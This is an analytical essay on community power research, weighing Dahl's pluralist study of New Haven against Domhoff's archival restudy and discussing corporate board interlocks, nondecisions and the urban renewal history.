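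The First New Haven National Bank was the clear centre of the network, with 52 connections to 28 organisations, more than any other member. One of Dahl's own informants, Harold Grabino of the city's Redevelopment Agency, had called this bank the "top of the power structure" and told the interviewer to look at who was on its board. The interviewer noted that this sounded like a quotation from Hunter. Domhoff says only that the match between Grabino's remark and the network data makes the idea worth investigating, which seems right.

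Domhoff also connects Yale to 13 local companies through eleven of its trustees, officers and professors. Four of the eleven were emeritus and account for six of the fifteen ties. It is a matter of judgement whether a retired professor on the board of a savings bank connects the university to the bank, but the tie is coded as 1 in a matrix either way.

#### Dahl's and Polsby's objections

Dahl replied in 1979. According to Domhoff, Dahl relied on a draft by Polsby to accuse him of excluding Jews and Italians, and Polsby then changed the passage before publishing his own reply in 1980. Domhoff answers that the clubs excluded them. The clubs admitted no Jews and few Italian Americans, and many of the small bankers and property owners on Dahl's list were Jewish or Italian, so these men could not have appeared on any list of New Haven's high society.

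Domhoff is right about who did the excluding, but the exclusion also partly supports Dahl. If a Jewish bank director had money but could not join the Lawn Club, then the people with money were not entirely the same as the people with social standing, which is what Dahl meant by dispersed inequalities. Domhoff could reply that such men mattered little among the city's big firms, but that is a point about how much money they had.

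Dahl also objected to the method in general. According to Scott, he thought positional researchers argue in a circle, because they presuppose an elite, look only at top positions, and so inevitably find one. Dahl's own count is a counterexample, since he began with prominent people and found two groups that barely overlapped. Hoffmann-Lange says most researchers who use the method expect to find pluralism, and she warns that the method can make power look more dispersed than it is.

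### What a shared director does

Suppose the lists are right and two firms share a director. The shared director might give one firm control over the other, carry information between them, help their leaders form a common outlook, or have no effect.

Louis Brandeis, the lawyer and later Supreme Court justice, argued in 1914 that a handful of bankers controlled American business through their seats on the boards of other companies. To test this, a researcher has to know who put each director on the board. A banker on a railway's board may be there to watch over a loan, while a railway president on a bank's board may be there because his name impresses customers. BᵀB, which counts the directors two companies share, contains the same number in both cases. According to Chu and Davis, banks were central early in the twentieth century because bankers sat on other companies' boards, but by the 1960s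 they were central because they had appointed prominent outside executives to their own. In New Haven, Domhoff found ties of both kinds.

By the 1980s sociologists were testing whether interlocks had any effects. Mark Mizruchi found that companies whose executives sat together on bank boards gave political donations to similar candidates, which suggests a common outlook. Gerald Davis found that controversial practices in corporate governance spread from board to board through shared directors. In *What Do Interlocks Do?*, Mizruchi (1996) reviewed rival accounts of the causes and effects of interlocks, at a time when criticism of this research was growing. One difficulty is that similar companies may choose similar directors, and so behave alike without influencing each other.

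Shi (2025), in *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions*, used mandatory retirement to estimate how much an interlock raises the likelihood that one firm copies the other. Many American companies make directors retire at a fixed age, commonly 70, 72 or 75. When a shared director reaches that age, the interlock usually ends for a reason unrelated to how alike the two firms are. The increase was 1.07 per cent for a stock split, 1.01 per cent for a large dividend increase, 0.64 per cent for a new share issue and 0.27 per cent for a first dividend. For the other four actions studied, including share repurchases, the effect was not statistically significant.

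This is good evidence that directors carry something from one board to another, but the effects are small, and calling them control would overstate them. Copying was also weaker when the shared director was busy. The people with the most seats, who add most to a network's density, may therefore pass on less from each board than their number of ties suggests.

#### Competitors with the same director

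Interlocks between competitors raise a more specific worry, that the shared director will help the two firms avoid competing. The Clayton Act of 1914 bans these interlocks whether or not anyone can show harm, so Congress treated the opportunity for harm as reason enough. Miles, Lemley and Van Loo (2025), in *Anticompetitive Directors*, still found 2,309 cases of one person sitting on the boards of two direct competitors. Among companies for which they knew at least five board members, 8.1 per cent had such a director.

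They also looked for cases in which two different people from the same investment fund sat on the boards of two competitors, and found them at 9.9 per cent of those companies. These ties don't appear in BᵀB because the two firms have no director in common. *Who Sits Where?* (2026), which automates the search for interlocks among Indian companies, discusses family relationships, such as father and daughter, which can connect two boards in the same way. Two firms can therefore be connected even if their entry in the matrix is zero.

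The evidence on whether interlocks cause harm is mixed. Miles and colleagues cite research that associates interlocks with higher prices and fewer new products, though they grant that shared directors also bring expertise. Virginia Tech (2025) describes a study in which companies with overlapping boards picked up one another's technology and became more alike, which reduced their profits. *Antitrust Crackdowns May Reduce Corporate Know-How*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a study that found little evidence of collusion and found that interlocked directors were more likely to push out chief executives who performed badly.

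### The thinning of the American network

For most of the twentieth century a few dozen people each sat on many of the largest American boards. The sociologist Michael Useem called them the "inner circle". Chu and Davis followed the boards of the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and smaller companies, and found that this group disappeared after 2000.

| S&P 1500 boards | 2000 | 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
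| Average number of other firms with which a firm shared a director | 7.14 | 4.98 |
| Average number of steps between two firms | 4.16 | 4.97 |
| People on exactly five boards | 44 | 11 |
| People on six or more boards | 17 | 0 |

(The steps are those between firms in the largest connected part of the network.)

The reason seems to be that companies stopped preferring directors who already held several seats. In 1997 a director with three or more seats was about 2.2 times as likely as a director with one seat to gain another within a year. By 2009 such a director was only 0.66 times as likely. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, investors began to see directors with many seats as having too little time for any of them. *Measuring Trends in Corporate Board Interlocking Amongst U.S. Firms* (Singh, 2023) extends these measures past 2010 and also reports strong declines in interlocks.

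Shi reports an apparently opposite trend, with the share of American board members holding more than one seat rising from 10 to 15 per cent between 1994 and 2023. But Shi's data cover 9,053 public companies, including many too small for the S&P 1500, so part of the disagreement may come from the cut-off. The two trends can also occur together, because one person on ten boards creates as many ties as 45 people on two boards each. If directors with ten seats disappear and those with two become somewhat more common, more people hold multiple seats but the network has fewer ties. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation* (2025) reports that nearly 85 per cent of S&P 1500 firms still shared a director with another in the early 2010s, so the loss of ties did not leave many of them isolated.

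Chu and Davis infer from simulations that the thinner network does less to unite business leaders politically. Tom Mills and G. William Domhoff (2023), in *The policy-planning capacity of the American corporate community*, doubt that business has lost its capacity to agree on policy. They argue that companies have worked out general policies in policy-planning organisations since at least the mid-1930s, so it matters little whether banks are still at the centre of the network. If they are right, someone who measured only corporate boards would mistake a change in where business leaders meet for a loss of unity.

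### Holding a post and using it

*Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of *Who Governs?*, says that treating potential power as actual power is perhaps the most common basic error in studies of this kind. In Dahl's measure, a post affects how large M would be if its holder acted, but it doesn't show whether he acted. Paul Renner, the banker in the invented road dispute, held the most posts in town and took no side. Dahl thought that most of New Haven's notables likewise had resources that they rarely turned into influence over the decisions he studied.

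The positional method also misses influential people who don't hold a post that would put them on the list. Hoffmann-Lange mentions those who are unusually well informed, have close connections to important people, or are very good at bargaining.

Mills regarded posts as only one part of the problem, and Domhoff adds that pluralists insisted even more strongly than Mills that nobody can infer an official's decisions from his social origins or career. Domhoff himself uses "who sits?" as one of four indicators, along with who benefits, who wins and who has a reputation for power.

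Scott defends the method by arguing that potential power matters more than Dahl allowed. If a council drops a plan because it expects the president of the biggest bank to object, his post has affected the outcome even though he did nothing. This can happen, and a list of posts is a good guide to whose objections a council might fear. But the council might instead have dropped the plan because of its cost, and we can't tell from the list which reason it had.

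## The decisional method: reconstructing who won in New Haven

To find out why a council dropped a plan, a researcher can ask the councillors and check their answers against the minutes, the newspapers and the memories of people on the other side. Most of the work in the decisional method consists of this kind of interviewing and checking. Dahl argued for the method in his 1958 article against Hunter and Mills, three years before he published his own results.

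### Dahl's test of a ruling elite

By a ruling elite, Dahl meant a minority whose preferences regularly prevail when people disagree about key political issues. (To prevail is to have the final outcome match one's own position when the other side wanted something else.) He set three conditions for a strict test of the claim that a city has such an elite:

1. The supposed elite is a well-defined group.
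2. There is a fair sample of key political decisions on which this group's preferences run counter to those of any other group that might plausibly be in charge.
3. In those cases, the group's preferences regularly prevail.

The third condition is really the result that would confirm the claim. In *A Critique of the Pluralist Model*, even Newton, a critic of pluralism, calls the article important and credits Dahl with trying to specify a method for such a test.

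Dahl insisted on a well-defined group because without one, nobody could disprove the theory. If a town's visible leaders turn out not to rule it, a believer can say that a hidden group rules from behind them. If a researcher finds that group and it doesn't rule either, the believer can propose another behind it, and so on without end. Elite theorists therefore have to say who the elite are before anyone looks at the decisions.

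The condition about disagreement keeps mere congruence between a group's wishes and the outcome from counting as power. Suppose a chamber of commerce got what it wanted in 45 of a city's last 50 decisions, but on 40 of the 50 everybody else wanted the same thing. Only the ten disputed decisions are evidence about the chamber's power, and it won five of them.

Dahl also warned against generalising from a single field, so the sample has to cover several kinds of decision.

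Dahl did not say how often a group has to win to meet the test of winning "regularly". Nobody can draw a fair sample of key decisions without some idea of what the full list would look like, and no city keeps such a list.

### The New Haven design

For *Who Governs?*, Dahl studied three issue areas. Domhoff and Scott between them give his reasons and many of the decisions.

| Issue area | Why Dahl chose it | Some of the decisions |
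| --- | --- | --- |
| Party nominations | They determine who can end up in office | Nominations for mayor |
| Public education | It was the largest item in the city budget, at a quarter to a third of all spending, and schools affect most citizens at some time | Eye tests for pupils, teachers' promotions, juvenile delinquency, money for school libraries |
| Urban renewal | It involved a great deal of money, and business had an obvious interest in it | Setting up the Citizens Action Commission, rebuilding particular streets and squares |

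Urban renewal was a federally financed programme under which a city could buy land that its leaders had classed as slums, clear it, and resell it to developers, businesses or universities. The Citizens Action Commission was a committee of prominent residents that officially advised the city on its programme.

Dahl and his assistants traced who proposed and opposed each alternative, when and how proposals changed or failed, and who voted for what in the end. They interviewed fifty prominent citizens who had taken part in various decisions, and Wolfinger worked inside city hall for about a year. According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, they aimed to identify every person involved. That review dates the decisions to 1955–59, but those on education go back to 1953.

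Dahl then looked for people who had successfully initiated or vetoed a policy proposal, and called them leaders. Below them were subleaders, who had some direct influence, and the great majority of citizens, who had little or none.

In the invented road dispute, this scoring would credit Councillor Ruth Bell with one successful initiation, for the northern route. It would credit the tenants' association with a veto if the researcher concluded that its protests had stopped the southern route. The testimony of four councillors supports that conclusion, but reaching it still requires judgment, so the scoring is less mechanical than it sounds. It would give no credit to Paul Renner, the silent banker, or to the haulage firm that gained from the outcome.

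Counting successes can also mislead. One mayor makes twenty proposals and gets twelve through. Another makes only the eight she is sure of, and all eight pass. The first has more successes, but the second has a higher success rate (100 per cent against 60). Neither figure shows how likely the proposals were to pass if someone else had made them, which is the probability p₂ in Dahl's definition of power.

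### What Dahl found

*Nominations.* Leaders inside the two parties chose the candidates for mayor without help from the economic or social notables. Both parties required their leaders to live in the city, and most notables lived in the suburbs.

*Education.* Dahl examined eight decisions made between 1953 and 1959. In all but a few cases, the people who succeeded held official, public positions in the school system. The most important were Mayor Richard Lee and the people he had appointed to the Board of Education. No economic notable played any part, and only a handful of social notables did.

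*Urban renewal.* The notables were much more visible here. By Domhoff's summary, 27 times as many took part as chance would produce, mainly because so many sat on the advisory committee, but they still made up only 10 per cent of the participants. These figures measure participation rather than influence, and Dahl had evidence that the committee passively approved what Mayor Lee brought to it. Dahl credited the programme to Lee, who had to "wheedle, cajole, recruit, organize, plan, negotiate" and more to win the support he needed.

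Very few people were leaders in more than one of these areas. According to Scott, Dahl found that many people initiated or vetoed something but tended to be active only where they had a professional or occupational interest. Only elected politicians had a central part in more than one proposal. Dahl concluded that the economic notables were "simply one of the many groups out of which individuals sporadically emerge" to influence officials.

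This left the question of how policies in the different areas fitted together. Dahl considered five possibilities:

- The economic notables might settle everything in private.
- An elected executive might hold together a coalition of other coalitions.
- Several "chieftains" might negotiate more or less as equals.
- Separate leaders might each control one field and leave the others alone.
- Rival leaders might fight it out.

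Dahl rejected the idea that economic notables secretly ran New Haven, but he found all four of the other patterns of leadership he had considered. Before 1953, separate leaders controlled separate fields. A coalition of chieftains followed for a short time, and then Mayor Richard Lee built a coalition around his office. The two parties kept fighting each other throughout. A researcher who had done the same study in 1952 would therefore have described a different city. New Haven under Lee also had a more central figure than the word "pluralism" might suggest, though he could lose the next election.

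#### The case against a hidden elite

Dahl rejected the idea that the notables ruled New Haven privately, partly because he thought a secret group would have been discovered. In cities where such people were supposed to rule covertly, he pointed out, scholars and journalists had found them without much difficulty. In New Haven, several years of investigation had turned up no clue, and none of the fifty prominent citizens had hinted at such a group.

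This is good evidence against a conspiracy, but business could have a lot of influence without one. Harold Grabino, the redevelopment official who put the First New Haven National Bank at the top of the power structure, also told Dahl's interviewer that nothing in town got done without the bank's support. He may have exaggerated, but he described a bank whose agreement everybody knew they needed, which doesn't require a secret group. Lee had no reason to propose anything he knew the bank would refuse, so a record of initiations and vetoes is a poor measure of this sort of influence.

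Dahl recognised this kind of influence when voters had it. He distinguished direct influence over decisions from indirect influence, and held that most citizens have a moderate amount of indirect influence because elected leaders keep citizens' "real or imagined preferences" in mind. He admitted that he could not measure this indirect influence, partly because leaders also shape what their constituents want. His tally of direct influence would leave out any proposal that Lee avoided for fear of the voters or the bankers. But if we count such a proposal as evidence of influence when Lee feared the voters, we should also count it when he feared the bankers.

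### Choosing the issues

A decisional study can only be as good as its selection of decisions. Polsby, in *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963), proposed ranking issues by four things:

- how many people the outcome affects
- how many different kinds of resources it distributes
- how much of those resources it distributes
- how drastically it changes the existing distribution

Researchers choosing which issues to study can apply Dahl's own rule that people must actually disagree about them. They can also ask informants which issues matter, as Hunter did in Atlanta. Domhoff complains that Dahl asked neither business leaders nor knowledgeable observers this question, and relied on his own sense of what was visible and important.

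Urban renewal does well on all four of Polsby's criteria. Public education also does well as an issue area, since it took so much of the budget and affected so many families, but choosing an important issue area doesn't guarantee that the decisions inside it are important. An eye-testing programme, for example, distributes very little and changes almost nothing.

#### Were nominations and schools worth studying?

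Domhoff argues that Dahl could have learned much about business power only from renewal. He considers nominations a procedure for filling posts that involves no conflict over policy. To make them relevant, Dahl would have had to show that it mattered to business who was nominated. Domhoff sees no evidence that it did, since business could reach the Democratic mayor through campaign money and personal contact.

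This objection seems hasty. The people who nominated Lee affected policy a great deal if his skills got renewal moving, but much less if renewal would have gone ahead under any mayor, as Domhoff tries to show from archives that Dahl did not use. So the value of nominations as an issue area depends on who was right about renewal.

Domhoff has a stronger argument about the schools. Dahl himself wrote that most social notables and many economic notables who lived in the city sent their children to private schools, and that their interest in the public schools was "ordinarily rather slight". Notables in the suburbs used the suburban schools. A group that doesn't care about a decision will not fight over it, so its absence from the list of winners is weak evidence of what it could do if it tried.

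Business leaders did care what the schools cost, and Domhoff thinks they controlled school spending through the city's Board of Finance. The mayor appointed its members, who came overwhelmingly from business. The board recommended a tax rate, which the elected aldermen could raise but not lower, and prepared departmental budgets, which the aldermen could cut but not increase. Domhoff concludes that Lee could do nothing for the schools without the business elite's approval.

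The limit on budgets was a real constraint, but Domhoff's conclusion is too strong. Board membership is positional evidence, and Mayor Lee chose the members. To show that business prevailed over the schools, we would want cases in which Lee asked for money and the board refused.

#### Decisions that no official makes

In *Aseptic Neutrality*, Petras (1970) makes the broader objection that Dahl studied only issues that government officials decide. This leaves out corporate decisions about jobs, income and economic growth, which most people care about more than they care about the school board. Petras quotes Dahl as saying that New Haven's politicians took the existing social and economic structure "as given, except for minor details". If so, Petras argues, studying politicians' decisions covers only those minor details.

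Petras has a point about importance, since the closure of a large factory would rank far above an eye test by Polsby's criteria. But the dispute was about influence over public decisions, and finding that a company's managers decide what the company does isn't very informative. Dahl's findings are about the part of life in New Haven that its government controlled. He could reasonably study that part, as long as nobody takes "no one group rules the city government" to mean "no one group has much power over people's lives".

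Petras also faults Dahl for not working out who gained and who lost. Companies got cleared land in good locations, while several hundred slum dwellers and some small businessmen suffered directly. These facts matter a great deal for judging the programme, but they aren't enough to show who caused it.

#### New Haven and the 1958 test

Cases that meet Dahl's own conditions are surprisingly hard to find in *Who Governs?*. His test needs decisions on which the supposed elite and others wanted different things. Dahl says the notables had little interest in the schools, and he gives no sign that they fought the parties over candidates. On renewal, he thought most of them first opposed Lee, the mayor, as a politician, but they too wanted to save the downtown, so the programme as a whole was not a victory for him over them.

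Dahl could reply that an elite that leaves the schools and the choice of mayor to other people is not ruling the city, whatever its reasons. He also reports that, even under a Republican mayor who wanted to keep their support, the economic notables could neither agree on a renewal programme nor put one through. If he is right, this suggests that they lacked the unity or the means to get something they wanted. But neither point shows that they would have lost an open fight with Lee. Dahl's study is a stronger argument against the claim that business leaders ran everything in New Haven than against the claim that they could get their way when they cared.

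### Counting wins when decisions differ in size

Even with a good list of decisions, a researcher has to judge how much each one counts. In an invented city, a federation of neighbourhood groups and a chamber of commerce oppose each other on ten decisions. The federation wins eight, on things like playgrounds, library hours and street crossings. The chamber wins the other two, on a parking garage and a new road into the business district.

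If every decision counts the same, the federation scores 8/10, or 80 per cent. But the ten decisions involve $50 million in total, and the garage and the road account for $45 million of that. Weighted by money, the federation scores 10 per cent, or $5 million, and the chamber scores 90 per cent.

In general, if decision i has weight wᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 when an actor wins it and 0 when the actor loses, then

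score = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The score is the share of decisions won if all weights equal 1, and the share of the money if the weights are dollars. Even moderate weights can change the ranking. If the eight small decisions have a weight of 1 each, the chamber moves ahead once the garage and the road have a weight of more than 4 each.

Dollars are not always the right weights. A decision to desegregate a swimming pool may cost nothing and would then get no weight. Decisions could instead be weighted by the number of residents affected, but that treats a slightly longer drive to work as equal to losing one's home. It seems best to publish the list of decisions with more than one set of weights, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on the weights. The choice would matter little if the federation were ahead on every reasonable weighting, but here it matters a lot, so "80 per cent" would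 be misleading on its own.

### Demands that never became issues

Weighting the decisions cannot recover the nondecisions that Bachrach and Baratz thought the decisional method missed. Their example is a professor who privately resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but says nothing when the moment comes. He may be afraid of looking disloyal, or he may expect to lose. Either way, the minutes contain no proposal and no vote. A city can have many such people, and those who benefit from their silence may have helped to produce it. In a passage quoted in *Winter Reading*, a City Ethics blog post about the book, Dahl wrote that people outside politics rarely generate political issues. He meant this as a description of who takes part, but Bachrach and Baratz would see it as a reason to ask what happens to everyone else's complaints.

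Richard Merelman replied in 1968 that such critics had made their theory impossible to disprove. If there is open conflict, they can say the elite allows it because the issue is trivial, and if there is none, they can say the elite has suppressed it. Wolfinger added a practical objection in 1971. An unlimited number of things fail to happen in any city, and a researcher has to choose which to explain. To call one a nondecision, the researcher also has to know that people would have made a demand if nobody had stopped them. They may have been content or had other things to do.

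Merelman and Wolfinger are right about cases where silence is the only evidence of suppression, but many cases leave other evidence. Someone who was threatened or lost a job can tell an interviewer about it. Researchers can also compare places. Matthew Crenson, in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), studied two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, while Gary, where U.S. Steel was by far the largest employer, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had held the issue back, even though the company did little. The cities may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove his explanation, but the comparison gives some idea of what might have happened in Gary without U.S. Steel.

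### The cost in labour

Frederick Frey, commenting on this exchange in 1971, raised the practical difficulty that reconstructing a decision properly takes so much labour that a study can cover only a few issues. Dahl had assistants and spent several years on three issue areas in one city. Scott says that many political scientists and sociologists have imitated Dahl, but that few have looked at processes and outcomes in as much detail.

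A small number of issue areas makes it easy to miss a group whose power is limited but real. Imagine a city with 30 issue areas, in five of which business leaders always get their way. If a researcher picks three areas at random, the probability that he misses all five is

(25/30) × (24/29) × (23/28) ≈ 0.57

so he would more often than not find no sign of business control. With ten areas, the probability falls to about 0.11.

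Dahl chose his issue areas deliberately rather than at random. He included urban renewal partly because business could be expected to care about it, so he was less likely to miss business influence than this calculation suggests. But one can't generalise statistically from three deliberately chosen issue areas to estimate what share of New Haven's public decisions the notables controlled.

Scott points out that researchers may also fail to reach the people who really made a decision, especially if they made it behind closed doors. More interviews help only if the interviewers know whom to look for and those people are candid. A mayor, for example, has obvious reasons to describe a popular programme as his own idea.

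Some of this work can be reused, however. A later researcher can re-examine the same decisions using documents that were unavailable the first time, and can reread the original interviews with different questions in mind. Dahl gave Domhoff access to the interview transcripts from the late 1950s, and Domhoff came to regard them as some of the best evidence against Dahl's conclusions.

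## New Haven's urban renewal re-examined from the archives

Domhoff reconstructed New Haven's urban renewal for *Who Really Rules?* (1978) partly from Dahl's interview transcripts. He also read the minutes of the Chamber of Commerce and the City Plan Commission, the records of the Redevelopment Agency (the city body responsible for renewal) and the files of Yale administrators, and he interviewed many of the planners and businessmen himself. He later used the papers of Mayor Lee and his staff, which opened in the 1990s. Domhoff and Dahl studied the same decisions but disagreed about who was behind them.

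### The mayor's programme

In Dahl's account, New Haven had plans but no programme until Richard Lee became mayor in 1954. Dahl blamed the delay on the expense, the lack of any political process for agreeing on a plan, and officials who expected to lose more votes than they gained by pushing one. Lee saw a political opportunity in renewal, and he put Edward Logue, a lawyer who had worked on his campaign, in charge of every city department involved. He also recruited bankers, industrialists, union leaders and professors to the Citizens Action Commission. Stone and Whelan, in *Through A Glass Darkly*, quote Lee's description of this alliance as "the biggest set of muscles in New Haven".

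In Dahl's account, the business leaders were followers. Lee told Dahl that he had trouble finding a chairman for the commission, and that one elderly industrialist thought the project was doomed. Once formed, the commission initiated almost nothing. Dahl thought the city received so much federal money because Lee and his aides were unusually good at getting it.

### Plans older than the mayor

Domhoff begins the story in 1941, when leaders of the Chamber of Commerce were pressing for a citywide plan. They overcame the objections of a mayor who worried about the cost. The City Plan Commission, chaired by a telephone company executive, then hired Maurice Rotival, a French planner teaching at Yale. In 1943 Rotival proposed institutional buildings for Oak Street, a poor neighbourhood bordering the business district, between the Yale campus and the medical school.

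Douglas Orr, an architect who worked for Yale, the hospital and the telephone company, agreed in 1944 that the land was too valuable for low-rent housing. He wanted to use it for the business district, highways, professional buildings near the hospital, and homes for professionals and graduate students. When the city cleared Oak Street in the 1950s, the land went to a highway, a telephone company headquarters, a hospital extension and apartments.

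Records link the plans to the project. The Redevelopment Agency hired Rotival again in 1951, he recommended Oak Street as the first project, and the agency took the idea to Yale that October, two years before Lee was elected mayor. The match between Orr's proposal and the result would not by itself show that the proposal influenced it, since any planner might have seen that a hospital would want the land next door.

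The agency needed Yale because federal rules required a private body willing to buy the cleared land. Domhoff looked hard for evidence that Yale's leaders had wanted Oak Street in the early 1940s and found none. But by 1950, a committee of Yale's trustees led by the banker Prescott Bush had called for $80 million in gifts, a quarter of it for buildings, and complained about the shortage of student housing. Yale's president, Whitney Griswold, told Dahl that without the university's commitment to bid, the Oak Street project "would have died aborning".

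Domhoff calls this a "smoking gun" in Dahl's own data, and it is hard to reconcile with Dahl's view that Yale was in a weak political position. But Yale did not get the land. Rival developers complained that the city was giving it away, and Yale lost the public auction in 1957 after refusing to bid more than $1,150,000. Griswold told Dahl that he wasn't sorry, because somebody would build the apartments anyway. Yale's promise was essential to the application, but by the time of the auction another buyer could replace Yale.

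### Were the business leaders reluctant?

The Chamber of Commerce minutes from November 1953, the month of Lee's election, are the best evidence in Domhoff's restudy. On 9 November, chamber leaders met the city planner to ask how they could pressure the state highway commissioner. The next day they decided to seek a meeting with Lee and urge him to start work. On 19 November they explained "the entire program" to him over lunch at the New Haven Lawn Club. He said he agreed with it entirely, and one of the chamber leaders was impatient for construction to start.

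The people who kept these minutes had no reason to expect a political scientist to read them. The minutes show business leaders worrying that the mayor might be slow to act, the reverse of what Lee later told Dahl. Domhoff acknowledges that the minutes don't prove the chamber caused the programme. They also suggest that the chamber could not start the work without the mayor.

Domhoff found that of the three men who turned down the chairmanship of the Citizens Action Commission, one had recently had a heart attack and the other two were elderly. Eugene Rostow, a Yale law professor who advised Lee, told Dahl that the chamber was "very eager to get in and take over" and that Lee's side had deliberately limited its role. Lee had told the chamber at the November lunch that the commission's main purpose would be to sell the programme to the public. The commission's passivity is therefore weak evidence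 of what businessmen wanted, since nobody had intended it to take the initiative.

### Why the programme started when it did

At the meeting on 9 November, the planner listed several obstacles. The state supreme court had not yet ruled on whether redevelopment was constitutional, and nobody had settled whether the city or the state would pay for the Oak Street Connector, the highway meant to bring shoppers downtown. Both problems had little to do with the outgoing mayor's lack of energy.

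Urban renewal also faced a national obstacle. According to a history quoted on Domhoff's website Who Rules America?, slum property was often profitable, so its owners were reluctant to sell, and a developer who did buy it still had to pay for demolition. The Housing Act of 1949 offered cities federal help, but according to Domhoff, no federally funded project anywhere got past the planning stage until Congress amended the law in 1954 to make it more attractive to real estate interests.

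Lee took office the same year, so New Haven's history alone is not enough to separate the effect of the new mayor from that of the new law. Other cities provide a better test. If no other city could proceed before 1954, New Haven's failure to do so under Lee's predecessor is weak evidence that it lacked a leader. Stone and Whelan describe similar alliances of business and city hall after the Second World War in Chicago, Boston, Pittsburgh and St Louis, so one unusual mayor is also unlikely to explain why renewal arrived.

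But the change in the law doesn't explain how well New Haven used it. Lee and Logue replaced the agency's director, redid the federal application and persuaded the state to build the highway without a city contribution, although the state's engineers didn't think traffic justified it. Domhoff agrees that they were skilful and that the programme needed a great deal of coordination.

### Why New Haven got so much money

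By 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 per resident in federal renewal grants, compared with $453 in Newark and $409 in Boston. Domhoff attributes this "almost entirely" to Yale, and above all to Prescott Bush. Bush, a Connecticut Republican, entered the Senate after the 1952 election and remained a Yale trustee. He joined the committee that oversaw urban renewal and helped sponsor the 1954 amendments.

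Bush certainly helped. In March 1955 the head of the federal housing agency answered an inquiry from him with a letter about New Haven's application. Approval of $7.65 million in loans and grants for Oak Street arrived a week before that year's election, and Bush and Lee announced it together, though they belonged to opposite parties. Lee won by 20,000 votes. Ralph Taylor, the redevelopment director, told Dahl that the next, larger project, on Church Street, stretched the federal rules so far that the city had to ask Bush to press for it. Dahl replied that he didn't really understand why Bush had been so helpful.

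To show that more than Lee's talent was involved, Domhoff compared whole states.

| Area | Federal renewal commitments per resident, to 1972 |
| --- | --- |
| Connecticut | $175 |
| Connecticut without New Haven | $132 |
| Massachusetts | $110 |
| Pennsylvania | $95 |
| New Jersey | $72 |
| New York | $70 |

Even without its largest programme, Connecticut did better than Massachusetts with Boston included. This supports the idea that somebody was helping the whole state, and Senator Bush is a plausible candidate. But help for every city in Connecticut can't explain why New Haven did so much better than the others. Its extra money must have been due to something particular to New Haven, which could be Yale, Lee or both.

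The dates are another problem. By his own account, Bush spent ten years on the committee, so he left it around 1963, but the totals run to 1972 and Lee was mayor until 1969. The city's fame may also have kept money coming. According to a column in The American Prospect, its image as a "model city" attracted a lot of federal and foundation funds. Early grants would have helped to bring later ones, whoever deserved the credit for the first. Domhoff has shown that Dahl left out an important ally in Washington, but these figures can't support a claim as strong as "almost entirely".

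### The bank and Church Street

The Church Street project was meant to rebuild the main shopping district with a federal grant of $13.3 million and a loan of $25.8 million. Dahl credited the idea to Logue, who drew the boundaries on a city map late one night.

The transcripts contain an episode that Dahl left out of this story. An earlier, privately financed scheme had collapsed because some local businessmen held out for high prices. According to Logue and a colleague, city officials then took a more modest plan to the First New Haven National Bank in the spring of 1956. The bank's leaders said they would support the project only if the city did it properly and on a large scale. Both stories can be true if Logue drew his bold boundaries after the bank had asked for something bigger.

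The bank also wanted to own its new site, and officials agreed to sell even though the city's general policy for the project was to lease land. This is one of the clearest cases in the restudy of the bank prevailing over city hall. But the bank could not make the other property owners accept a reasonable price, and shopkeepers who learned from the newspapers that they would lose their premises caused further delays.

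Lee had at least one success of his own. According to Logue, chamber leaders thought the Citizens Action Commission should deal with harbours and industry, and Lee's side had to persuade them that it should also cover schools, housing and health. Domhoff is unsure how serious this disagreement was, because the chamber's former director did not remember it.

### Replies and later histories

According to Domhoff, the replies that Dahl published in 1979 and Polsby in 1980 were about the lists of notables. Domhoff mentions no answer from either man about the chamber's minutes or Bush. Dahl's original argument offers a partial reply, which is that cities have many plans that nobody carries out, so the person who finally gets one built deserves credit for it. This supports the claim that Lee was important, but it doesn't show that he decided what the buildings were for.

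*Power in New Haven* (1972), a reassessment of Dahl's book in the *British Journal of Political Science*, appeared six years before Domhoff's book and so does not assess the archival evidence. But it illustrates a problem with counting initiations through the example of Sidney Silverman, the British MP whose bill abolished hanging. The bill was heading for failure until the government rearranged parliamentary business to let it pass. Dahl's scoring would credit Silverman with a successful initiation, although he could not have got the bill through on his own.

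*Power in New Haven* cites a book which says that the rebuilding of New Haven's city centre seemed likely to fail until Lee persuaded Macy's to open a department store there. Raymond Wolfinger, whom Domhoff quotes, adds that Lee reached Macy's through one of its directors, who was also a Yale trustee, while negotiating a $4.5 million loan from Yale, which the university granted.

Douglas Rae, a Yale political scientist who had worked in the city's government, returned to the subject in *City: Urbanism and Its End* (2003). According to a summary by PublicCEO, Rae starts in 1910, when he thinks New Haven's urban life was at its peak, and describes a long decline that renewal failed to stop. Domhoff reports that Rae deplores what happened to the poor residents whom the programme displaced, but sides with Dahl on how it came about. Rae's longer view makes both earlier accounts seem to overrate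 their protagonists a little, since neither the mayor nor the bank got the revived downtown they wanted.

### Where the story begins

The choice of a starting date had a large effect on who appeared to be in charge.

| If the account begins with | Who seems to have started it |
| --- | --- |
| Slum clearance for public housing, after the Housing Act of 1937 | Organised labour and a Democratic mayor |
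| The hiring of Rotival in 1941 | Planners and the Chamber of Commerce |
| The creation of the Redevelopment Agency in 1950 | Lee and his friends, or the chamber |
| Logue's appointment to run the programme in February 1955 | Lee and Logue |

Lee told Dahl that redevelopment "began in February of '55". Domhoff starts the story earlier, which is an improvement, because the intended uses of Oak Street were already on paper by 1944. But his starting point also suits his argument, since by his own account labour and the Democrats had been clearing slums in New Haven before Rotival arrived, although they did so to build public housing.

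A researcher can reduce this problem by choosing a separate starting point for each feature of the outcome. We have to go back to 1943 to explain why Oak Street became a site for institutions, but may only need to go back to 1956 to explain why the Church Street project was so big.

### Interviews and minutes

Lee and Logue were Dahl's main informants on renewal. Lee still hoped to become a governor or senator, and he had hundreds of copies of flattering magazine articles sent to possible supporters. Domhoff adds that even honest witnesses might have agreed on a wrong account of events from several years earlier, because by 1957 they had read the same articles.

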